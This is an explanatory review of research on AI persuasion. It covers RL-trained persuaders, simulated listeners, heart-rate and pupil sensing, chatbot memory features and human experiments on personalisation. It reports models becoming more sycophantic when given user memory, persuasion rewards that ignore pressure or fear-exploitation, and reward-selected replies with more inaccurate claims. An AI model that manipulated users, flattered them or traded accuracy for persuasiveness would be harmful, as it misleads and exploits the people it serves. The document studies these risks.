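Claude Haiku 4.5, made by Anthropic, performed best of the five models that had instructions but no training for the task. PROBE-RPO doubled Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of full acceptance, in shorter conversations. Most of the gain came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision. Refusals became slightly more common.

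After training, the persuader works without probes and takes only the conversation as input. Training has changed its policy, so it responds to the same hesitant reply from a listener with a different message than it would have before.

Liu, Shen and colleagues call that policy diagnose-then-act. About 80% of the trained persuader's opening messages contain an open question about the listener's concerns. Questions then become rarer, while detailed plans and requests for a commitment peak in the middle of the conversation. The persuader, a small model, did not find this pattern unaided. The instructions for every persuader in the study included the words "Diagnose first", and the model that scored strategy also checked for diagnostic questions. Training made the persuader much better at following advice it already had.

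The questions may not have caused the persuaders' success. The researchers labelled 5,108 of their messages and compared them with the results. Diagnostic questions were associated with the largest rises in B but had no significant link to acceptance. Stating who would do what, and by when, raised the chance of acceptance by about 16 percentage points but was associated with the lowest turn-by-turn rewards. When the researchers doubled the weight of the turn-by-turn reward, full acceptance fell to 30%, because the persuader won listeners over but often failed to secure a final agreement. A chatbot trained mainly on how its listener feels after each message can evidently learn to produce that feeling without learning much else.

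None of the three probes measures whether the listener feels pressured. The characters' instructions make many of them more resistant under pressure, which gives the persuader a reason to avoid it. But a remark that raised B by exploiting a character's fear would earn the same turn-by-turn reward as a sound argument. The paper suggests adding a question about pressure that would count against the persuader, but doesn't test this.

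*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes an earlier system that adapts to personality more explicitly. The researchers started with 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. The donors had filled in psychological questionnaires. The researchers used this data to train a predictor that reads the latest exchange at every turn and updates its estimate of the donor's personality, a list of 81 numbers. The system uses the estimate and the conversation so far to choose among 27 strategies, such as appealing to logic or praising the donor. It then usually retrieves a suitable sentence from the original conversations.

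The persuader trained on 1,000 conversations with donors played by a language model. Its reward weighted agreement to donate at 0.4, the donation amount at 0.4, and a penalty for changes of mind at 0.2. Zeng and colleagues compared three versions of the reward, each with and without the personality estimate, over 240 simulated conversations per setting. The versions with the estimate generally received higher rewards, and the penalty reduced the number of donors who backed out.

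This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study presents the gains only as curves, and three small models produced the rewards by estimating how well a conversation had gone. On the original data, those models explained 1.5% of the variation in agreement, 15.5% in donations and 6.3% in changes of mind, so a persuader could get a higher reward without raising any more money.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

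Both systems were trained and tested on simulated people. This is the usual practice, although Hackenburg and co-authors tried their persuasion reward model on human participants. Simulation is cheap and harms nobody, but a persuader trained this way learns what persuades the simulator. In the sample conversation that Zeng and colleagues print, the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give, and the simulated donor switches to the fundraiser's role, replying, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"

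*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much simulated listeners differ from people. Its system, PERSUASIONTRACE, has OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with a human participant about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". After every message from GPT-5, the participant rates their agreement with the claim from 0 to 100. Most earlier studies measured agreement only before and after the conversation, so they couldn't show when a belief changed.

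About half of the people barely changed their views, while the rest shifted a long way early on and then drifted partly back. If a chatbot were trained on turn-by-turn reactions, a reward for the early shift would overstate the effect that remained at the end.

The researchers then replaced the human listeners with language models. They had another model, GPT-5.4, read 50 conversations with each kind of listener, along with the belief ratings, and score how human the listener seemed. Real people scored 80.0 out of 100. An ordinary simulated listener scored 64.7, and one that also had a map of related beliefs in its instructions scored 64.2. A third simulated listener, which kept its beliefs in a separate network of probabilities and updated them by explicit rules after each message, scored 81.3. It used a language model only to interpret the arguments and write the replies.

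Since the judge was a language model, those scores need support from other tests. One such test revealed a serious flaw in ordinary simulators. The researchers built a deliberately weak persuader that only declared the claim true or false at every turn. On average, it moved the ordinary simulated listeners more than GPT-5's arguments did. In a conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 shifted the listener's belief by 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition shifted it by 0.89. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, including several leading models, repetition came second with the ordinary simulator, first with the one that had the map of beliefs, and last with the rule-based listener. A developer who trained a persuader on either of the first two listeners could therefore end up teaching it to repeat its claim instead of arguing for it.

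The rule-based listener had a much smaller advantage in predicting what particular people would come to believe. Its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for each of the other two listeners, and Moore, Goodman and colleagues treat this result as a pilot. The rule-based listener is more robust against silly arguments than ordinary simulators are, but the researchers haven't shown that it can stand in for a person.

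It is uncertain how much of this applies to PROBE-RPO. Its listeners have instructions to end a conversation that only repeats itself, so bare repetition should fail. The persuader also did well against two listener models it had not encountered before, with full acceptance rates of 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But all the listeners followed the same written rules about when to give in. The researchers designed those rules themselves, inspired by psychological theories, and nobody has checked the characters or the trained persuader against human listeners. The 52.5% therefore measures how well the persuader does with simulated listeners that follow these rules.

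Training against more varied listeners may make chatbots more persuasive. Cheng and colleagues trained persuaders against a mixture of simulated decision-makers, some of whom clung to their first impressions or overreacted to new evidence. These persuaders changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than persuaders trained only against Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, a model they hadn't trained with. That test still involved a language model persuading another language model, not a person.

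### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupils

A chatbot may be able to adapt to more than a human listener's words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset for four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. Each conversation lasted six to eight minutes, and the chatbot argued against opinions the participants had chosen. In half the conversations, the software added figures to the chatbot's context showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. Participants weren't told about the readings and wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell which conversations used them.

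In the first two conversations, before anyone knew about the readings, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without. The average shift was 0.57 points larger on a seven-point scale with readings, but with so few people the true difference could be from 0.06 to 1.07.

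It isn't clear that the readings themselves made the difference, because the researchers gave and removed them together with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a fitting tone. In an earlier check, four judges compared the chatbot's replies. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in almost every comparison when the chatbot had both readings and instructions, in 15% when it had instructions alone, and in 3% when it had readings alone. So the combination changed what the chatbot wrote, but the change may not have reflected what the person felt. With readings, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, so some of its success may have come from sounding more confident.

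Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about the sensing. The gap in rated persuasiveness then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but tiredness or familiarity could explain part of the change because the disclosure always came at the same stage. The study found no matching drop in how far opinions moved. One participant, who by then knew about the readings, said that during the conversation "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

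## How stored memory carries adaptation into later conversations

When a conversation ends, a chatbot loses its context, and with it everything it had inferred about the user. If Daniel, the clinic patient who kept asking for sources, came back for next winter's flu vaccination, the chatbot would have to start from scratch. With stored memory, the software could save a note, "Wants to see the evidence", and insert it into the context of the next conversation. The chatbot would then start with the 37% chance of persuading him that it had reached after his two requests, instead of the original 25%, provided that he hadn't changed in the meantime.

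### From a conversation to a note and back

A memory feature uses a language model to read the conversation and note whatever seems worth keeping. The software stores these notes outside the model, under the user's account. When the user writes something new, the software retrieves the notes that look relevant and inserts them into the context, where the model reads them like any other text.

The software often retrieves notes by similarity of meaning. A separate program converts each note into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the new message in the same way and picks the notes closest to it. If Daniel writes "Is the new jab any good?", the note about evidence should rank above one about his parking permit. Some note will always be the closest, even when none is relevant, so the software also needs a rule for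 when to insert nothing.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes that the chatbot wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that these notes depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and went stale. In April 2025 the company added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through many past chats to work out what to remember. A larger version, which began to reach users in June 2026, also revises its notes as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

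According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches these sources only when personal context is likely to improve the answer. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, though the summary leaves some details out.

Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, used to write a summary of the user's past chats every 24 hours and insert it into each new conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) describes the replacement, a set of short files on separate topics that Claude updates during the conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists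 what these files may hold, including the user's job and projects, the people in their life, and their "communication preferences and working style". Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user turns that on. On paid plans, it can also search old conversations when the user asks about them.

Google's Gemini can draw on a wider range of a user's personal data than other chatbots can, including Gmail, Calendar, Photos, searches and YouTube history, according to Google's help page. Users have to connect these apps themselves, whereas Google turned on memory of past Gemini chats by default. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini 3 can read about a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed that many times over. Google's software therefore searches for relevant items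 and condenses them to fit, which it calls context packing. For a question about restaurants near a hotel, it might look up the booking, the flight's arrival time and places where the user has eaten before.

In November 2026 Google added a page where people can see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. The page is officially available to adults in the United States who pay for a plan (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Emirates 24|7's *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) lists some of the page's headings, including important relationships, professional background, and travel.

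Stored memories can also affect later conversations more slowly, through retraining. OpenAI may use remembered information to improve its models unless a user with a personal account has turned this off. Google doesn't train directly on anyone's inbox, but Venkatachary explains that it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used to answer questions. So a note about Ruth's job could affect what a later model tells other people.

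### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Companies rarely let outsiders see what their chatbots have stored. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, therefore studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy. The data included 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users.

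The researchers searched the messages that led to saved notes for terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the notes, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without one, although a word search could miss a request in unusual phrasing. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined a larger collection of 7,051 memory updates and traced 95.36% of them to automatic extraction. Both results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that saved notes depended on strong cues.

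About 52% of the memories contained something psychological, such as a goal, a feeling or a belief. Much of this material was not very intimate. Nearly three-quarters of these notes recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences, and only 14% recorded emotions. Still, some of the notes would have been useful to anyone who wanted to influence these users. One recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money was short and doctors were hard to reach.

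Under the EU's legal definition, 28% of the memories held personal data, and 7% held data in the specially protected categories, most often health. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the memories. On a sample that the researchers labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 93% of the time for psychological content but only 74% for the legal categories, so the 28% is a rough figure.

The notes were mostly faithful to what people had written. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appeared in the user's history, including earlier notes. Shared words are a weak test of accuracy, however. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana," which the request implies but doesn't state. GPT-4o also compared the notes with the conversations and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased from them, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

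In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella examined 12,112 memories from 766 people and found most of them mundane. Both collections consist of separate saved notes, and the broader summary that ChatGPT now compiles in the background may contain a different proportion of mundane material.

### Memory and agreement

A chatbot tends to agree with a user more when it has context from their earlier conversations, though this varies a good deal between models. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask one, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models personal dilemmas, with and without context from the students' conversations. The dilemmas came from an earlier test based on a Reddit forum where people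 ask whether they have behaved badly. Another model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

When the context included a memory profile of the student, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with profiles, but its agreement rose by 25% when it had the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either, which suggests that a model can use memory without becoming more agreeable.

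Some models became more likely to agree that people had done nothing wrong, even when the context held invented conversations unrelated to the student. Agreement rose by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students also rated explanations of political topics, but these reflected their own views more strongly only when the model had guessed those views correctly.

A user may be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. The researchers, at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages for invented users. They varied the subject, the tactic (such as flattery or hostility), the stakes, and how open the user seemed to disagreement, which made 210 combinations. Fourteen models answered the same messages in different contexts.

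Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect in the comparison. A conversation with an invented user also raised it, even if the conversation belonged to somebody else, but a long analytical text lowered it slightly. Context length therefore can't be the cause, and something about personal conversation makes models more compliant. The researchers wrote the messages to invite agreement, so the increase doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The result still gives developers a reason to be careful about where in the context they insert a profile.

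Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, found much larger effects. They put 1,700 questions to six models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. The questions came from long conversation histories between pairs of people, with one of each pair recast as the user. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory than without. That range exaggerates the problem, because the score also penalises irrelevant personal remarks, and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user can hardly make any. The scores for sycophancy alone are more informative. They run from 0, for complete deference, to 100, for complete resistance:

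| Model | False facts, no memory | False facts, with memory | One-sided moral views, no memory | One-sided moral views, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 37.8–44.4 | 83.4 | 43.4–51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.6 | 55.8–62.0 | 87.8 | 56.2–67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.4 | 52.1–59.8 | 94.0 | 49.8–60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 40.8–56.9 | 91.8 | 55.4–60.6 |

Hu and colleagues also report that elaborate memory systems do worse than a simple search of past conversations. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference comes mostly from irrelevant personal remarks and partly from repeating nearly the same answer to different questions. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, the simple search scored 77.6 and the worst elaborate system scored 38.0. On repetition, the two scored 63.3 and 54.0, but on false facts they were less than a point apart.

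Part of the explanation is that the memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave each word of the notes more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention is a quantity inside the network that determines how much the network uses one word when processing another. Filtering or compressing the notes helped only a little, and often made the chatbot worse at using relevant memories.

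Google has seen the same tendency in its own product. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" and gives the example of a user who likes coffee shops, asks for help planning a trip to Australia, and gets an itinerary built around coffee. Another user with an upcoming marathon asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks. These mistakes are easy to notice, but a user who gets too much support for a bad decision may think the advice is good. Testing whether memory causes chatbots to give too much support requires trials that turn it on or off in people's own chatbots.

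### Remembering what persuades somebody

Almost all the notes discussed so far describe the user. Others record how the user responded to something the chatbot said, such as a note that Ruth changed her mind after the story about a friend who quit. With enough notes like that, a chatbot could refine its strategy towards one person over years.

In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses stored memory to help an insurance agent adapt to customers it talks to every year. They first created PERSIST, a set of 643 conversations in which 60 invented customers renew their car insurance between 2015 and 2025. Each customer has a temperament, such as sceptical or budget-conscious, a dominant personality trait and an income level. Events between conversations also affect how customers respond. For example, losing a job makes a customer more sensitive to price, and a bad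 experience with a claim lowers their trust. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated most of the customers' replies, while human annotators wrote some and reviewed every conversation.

For each customer and year, MERIT stores four types of memory:

- Session memory holds a summary of the conversation, the customer's profile, and whether the agent succeeded.
- Latent persuasion memory holds estimates of the customer's trust, sensitivity to price, readiness to decide and commitment. It also estimates how far logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals have each shifted the customer's readiness.
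- Strategy-outcome memory gives each persuasion strategy a weight, which rises when the strategy seems to be working. (These weights are entries in a record, separate from the weights inside the model.)
- Concession memory holds the opening price, the discounts the customer asked for, the agent's offers and the result, with a summary of which concessions helped.

The strategy weights change after every turn. A language model estimates how ready the customer is to decide, and the software averages the most recent estimates. It converts the average into a step, Δ, which is larger when readiness is higher. A learning rate, α, scales the step, and the software adds the result to the weight of the strategy, s, that the agent has just used:

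new w(s) = old w(s) + α × Δ

The paper doesn't give values for α or Δ, so the numbers in this example are invented. A customer named Meera is wondering whether to keep her comprehensive cover. The agent makes an emotional appeal by reminding her how frightened her children were after last year's accident. The emotional strategy has a weight of 0.30. The latest estimates of her readiness are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.7. If that average corresponds to a step of 0.5 and α is 0.1, the new weight is 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.35.

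This rule's weakness is that it depends on how ready Meera is, not on how much the appeal changed her mind. If her readiness had been 0.7 all along, the average would be the same and the emotional strategy would gain the same 0.05. Every strategy therefore looks good when a customer has already decided to renew. PROBE-RPO, the training method that rewards a persuader for each change in its listener, avoids this problem. MERIT partly makes up for it with the latent persuasion memory, which tracks shifts in readiness.

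The software adds the strategy weights to the language model's context, where they can influence the agent's next strategy but don't determine it. In the separate program that generated the PERSIST conversations, similar weights help select the strategy directly, and the paper gives the numbers for that program. Each of the six strategies has a weight for following each of the others. If the recent exchanges score above 0.80 for quality, the weight for the latest move rises by 0.005, and if they score below 0.40, it falls by 0.005. If all six options start with equal weights of 1/6, each has a 16.7% chance of being chosen. One success raises the chance of repeating the move to 17.1%, and twenty raise it to about 24%. At each turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro also rates how well every strategy suits the moment. If it rates one strategy twice as suitable as the others, that strategy's chance immediately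 rises from 16.7% to 28.6%, so a rating based on the customer's current mood can affect the choice more than twenty past successes.

The other half of MERIT is a library of explanations of why replies worked. The researchers build it in advance from the earliest 80% of each customer's conversations. At every turn, the agent's model writes three candidate replies. GPT-5 scores them for persuasiveness and explains why the best one is effective, and the software stores that reply with its explanation. When the agent later talks to the customer, the software retrieves the eight explanations most similar to the customer's latest message and adds them to the context, together with the relevant memories from earlier years.

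The library records GPT-5's judgment of what ought to persuade a person like Meera, because GPT-5 picks one of the three candidate replies before any customer responds to them. The paper overstates this by calling the library a record of which strategies succeed with each customer and why.

### How well MERIT works

MERIT builds on earlier systems that learn from experience by writing notes for later use. According to Kirti and colleagues and Tablan and colleagues, Reflexion has a model criticise its own attempts in words and use the criticism when it tries again, while ExpeL compares successes with failures during a training phase and extracts reusable lessons. Neither system was designed to remember how a particular person responds to persuasion.

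Kirti and colleagues compared these systems using two language models, a small one called Qwen 2.5 3B and a much larger one called GLM-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the replies for persuasive appeal from 1 to 5:

| System | Qwen 2.5 3B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| Reflexion | 2.83 | 3.42 |
| ExpeL | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Search of past sessions | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| RecurSum, a running summary | 2.93 | 4.68 |
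| MERIT | 4.10 | 4.74 |
| MERIT without the library | 2.56 | not reported |

MERIT had the highest score with both models, but with the larger one, a running summary of past conversations came within 0.06 points of it. By the judge's scores, an ordinary memory of the customer helped a capable model nearly as much as a detailed record of strategies.

Kirti and colleagues argue that the library matters as much as the memories, because removing it cut the score from 4.10 to 2.56. But removing any one of the four memory types had a similar effect, cutting the score to between 2.24 and 2.57. All of these scores are well below the 3.25 that the plain model earned with no memory. The researchers conclude that the parts depend strongly on one another. That may be true, but if an incomplete MERIT performs worse than the plain model, the size of the drop is a poor measure of what the library contributes.

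Three human annotators also compared MERIT with RecurSum, both running on the small model, in 75 pairs of dialogues. They thought MERIT did more to advance the sale in 51 pairs and less in 15. Their judgments support the automatic scores, but the annotators were reading the dialogues rather than deciding whether to buy insurance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated all the customers and also judged the replies, so it may have favoured replies that suit the sort of customer it writes. The comparison also relies on ratings of individual replies. Kirti and colleagues report that between 70% and 83% of customers accepted each year, but they don't compare acceptance under MERIT with acceptance under the plain model. MERIT therefore writes replies that look more persuasive, but nobody yet knows whether it would sell more insurance. The library also doesn't grow while the agent is working, because the researchers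 fix its contents before the test begins.

### Lessons that outlast a model

Tablan and colleagues' banking agent had a firmer basis for its lessons than MERIT has. It wrote each rule only after a program had checked whether the bank's records had ended up in the correct state. Combining this method with MERIT's kind of memory would be straightforward for a sales agent, since a purchase is as easy to check as a bank balance, and each rule would then record what had sold.

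Such rules can move between models. Tablan and colleagues had two models write notes during runs in which they were corrected after failures, then gave each model the other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 7 points with Mistral Large's. A company that replaced its chatbot's model could therefore keep what the old one had learned.

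Notes from one conversation can also affect how a chatbot treats other customers, because the researchers' memory system is shared between conversations. Suppose a sales agent finds that a hesitant customer buys after hearing that only two sofas are left, and saves a rule to mention low stock whenever somebody hesitates. The agent would then apply the rule to every later customer who hesitates, so the tactic would spread across all of the company's customers within hours, without retraining.

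### Strategy records in public chatbots

No public chatbot is known to keep a record like MERIT's. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pages about their memory features mention facts, preferences, projects and relationships, but not which arguments have persuaded a user. OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT's memory recalls facts, follows preferences and stays up to date, but not whether it helps persuade the user. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores, which rose between 2025 and 2026 from 67.9% to 82.8% for recall, from 55.3% to 71.3% for preferences and from 52.2% to 75.1% for accuracy over time.

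The companies' descriptions don't fully show whether stored memories include notes on how to influence a user. ChatGPT's memory summary omits some of what the system can use, and Dash and colleagues didn't look for such notes when they sorted their 2,050 memories by psychological and legal category. Claude's files on communication preferences come closest. They could include a harmless note like "Prefers short answers", but also "Responds well to encouragement", which describes a way to win somebody over.

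A chatbot may not need a separate record of what it tried and how the user responded, because old conversations already contain both. If Ruth returns to the subject of her job and the software retrieves last month's chat, the model can read that she argued with the pension figures and softened after the story about her friend. No one has labelled the story a success, but a capable model could infer that from her reply. It is unknown whether the models in public use do so. A company that sells through its chatbot could easily add such labels, since its software already records which customers bought something.

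## What experiments with people show about adaptation and influence

In the largest experiment on whether knowing a person well helps in persuading them, it made very little difference. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three studies with 76,977 British adults, who discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that argued for one side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

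### What personal data added

Talking to a model shifted people's opinions more than reading a message from it. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 7 points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by about 10, an advantage of 41%. For GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

The comparison doesn't show whether this advantage comes from adaptation or from the amount of argument. A chatbot can answer a person's own objections, which a fixed text can't, but nine minutes of conversation also contain far more argument than 200 words do.

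The researchers tested the effect of personal data in three ways. First, they put participants' opening ratings and their written reasons for them into the model's context. Second, they fine-tuned models on past conversations together with the same information and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Third, they trained a reward model on all of this data and used it to choose the replies. On average, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. A typical conversation in these experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for about a twentieth of that.

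Even without personal data, the chatbots could adapt to what participants wrote during the argument, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of knowing about someone in advance. A memory feature gives a chatbot trying to persuade someone a similar advantage at the start of a new chat.

### A reward model trained on belief change

Learning what had persuaded other people helped much more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone. The model predicts, from the conversation so far, how much the person will have changed their mind by the end. At every turn, they used its predictions to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies (best-of-N selection).

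On two open models from Meta's Llama family, the method added 2.32 points, more than five times what personal data added. The smaller model, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suspect that those models write similar candidates, which gives the reward model less to choose from. They also think a stronger version is possible, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. The reward model could pick better wording but could not switch strategies, for example from storytelling to statistics.

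Fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not work nearly as well. It added 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that conversations often succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, so a model that imitates them learns little about technique. The reward model partly avoids this problem in use because it compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

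The more persuasive replies contained more factual claims, but a smaller share of those claims were true. Using the reward model to select replies added about one checkable claim per conversation on the open models and cut the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Accuracy fell more when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

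Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. The errors look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. But a reward for belief change doesn't account for accuracy, so nothing in the selection limited the errors.

Ordinary product development increased persuasion more than personal data or the reward model did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was probably about the same size. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower in the newer version. OpenAI's further training between the two releases so increased persuasion about eight times as much as using personal data did.

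### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Other experiments seem to show that personal data matters a great deal. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and co-authors had people debate either another person or GPT-4. According to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 in that study raised the odds of opinion change by 81.7% relative to human debaters when it had basic demographic facts about its opponent. If a human had an even chance of changing someone's mind, GPT-4 would have a 65% chance. Psychological data may help too. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which ChatGPT matched its messages to readers' personalities or political outlook. These messages did better than generic ones in readers' judgements and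 in how much readers were willing to pay or donate.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Lisa Argyle and co-authors found that neither tailoring a message nor holding a conversation made a model more persuasive than a single generic paragraph. Petrova (2026) describes the experiment in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. Nearly 3,700 American adults gave their views on immigration or on schools, and a model then argued against them. Some read the generic paragraph, and others read one that the model had tailored to their demographic details. A third group debated the model for six turns. With a fourth, the model used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique in which questions lead people to find their own reasons to change. Opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 points on average, and motivational interviewing was often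 the least effective method.

In one experiment, personal context made a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 British participants about the fictional city of Harborview, which was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants said whether they approved and how confident they were in the experts. They then talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated. Everyone got the same arguments, but for half the participants the assistant explained them through the person's job, studies or hobbies. Independently of this, half got a warm version with greetings, praise and emojis.

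The plain, neutral assistant had the largest effect on people's confidence in the experts. Adding either personal context or warmth alone reduced that effect by about 7 points out of 100, but the version with both had about the same effect as the neutral one. Among people who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four versions.

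Several things could reconcile these results, most importantly the studies' different comparison groups. The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4, given personal data, with human debaters, so it combines any effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 already had. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), models outperformed people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation, which suggests that the advantage over humans needn't come from personal data. Yazan and colleagues describe a clearer case. After three experiments on political persuasion, Lin and co-authors ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. Their fourth experiment included a group without personalisation and found no significant difference.

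The content of the arguments also matters. Argyle's team checked that the core claims were the same in every condition, and Yazan's assistant had a fixed list of arguments, so personal details could change only how the arguments were presented. In Hackenburg's experiments, however, a longer conversation could bring in new claims. That would explain why dialogue was more persuasive than a static message in those experiments but not in Argyle's study.

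Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring messages to the usual personal data, such as age or party, should do nothing if the person doesn't care much about those traits, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. This is plausible for demographic details, but Hackenburg's models were also given the participants' own reasons for their opinions, which should be among the most relevant personal data.

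Yazan's result may depend on how openly the assistant tailored its replies. It told people, "Let me explain it based on your background in", followed by their field. That may have made them suspicious, whereas a commercial chatbot can use a memory without mentioning it. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about flood budgets. Once the researchers allowed for length and readability, the separate effects of context and warmth were no longer significant. Studies with a proper comparison group suggest that knowing the listener in advance has so far added little to political persuasion, and Yazan's result is not enough to conclude that personal context generally backfires.

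### Newer models and a trial in a bookshop

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models newer than those in Hackenburg's experiments on 19,145 people, using American debates about the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. A conversation with a model raised support for lower fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. In the second of two experiments, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error on these averages overlap, but the order was the same on both issues.

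This comparison had no group with personal data, so it can't show whether newer models use such data better. It does suggest that relying on facts isn't always the most persuasive approach. Instructions to rely on information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When the researchers rated the conversations for ten strategies, citing sources and numbers was not clearly linked to changes of opinion. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a representative, was most strongly linked, though a model may make such suggestions to people who already agree with it. A reward model trained on one chatbot's conversations might therefore reward the wrong strategies in another.

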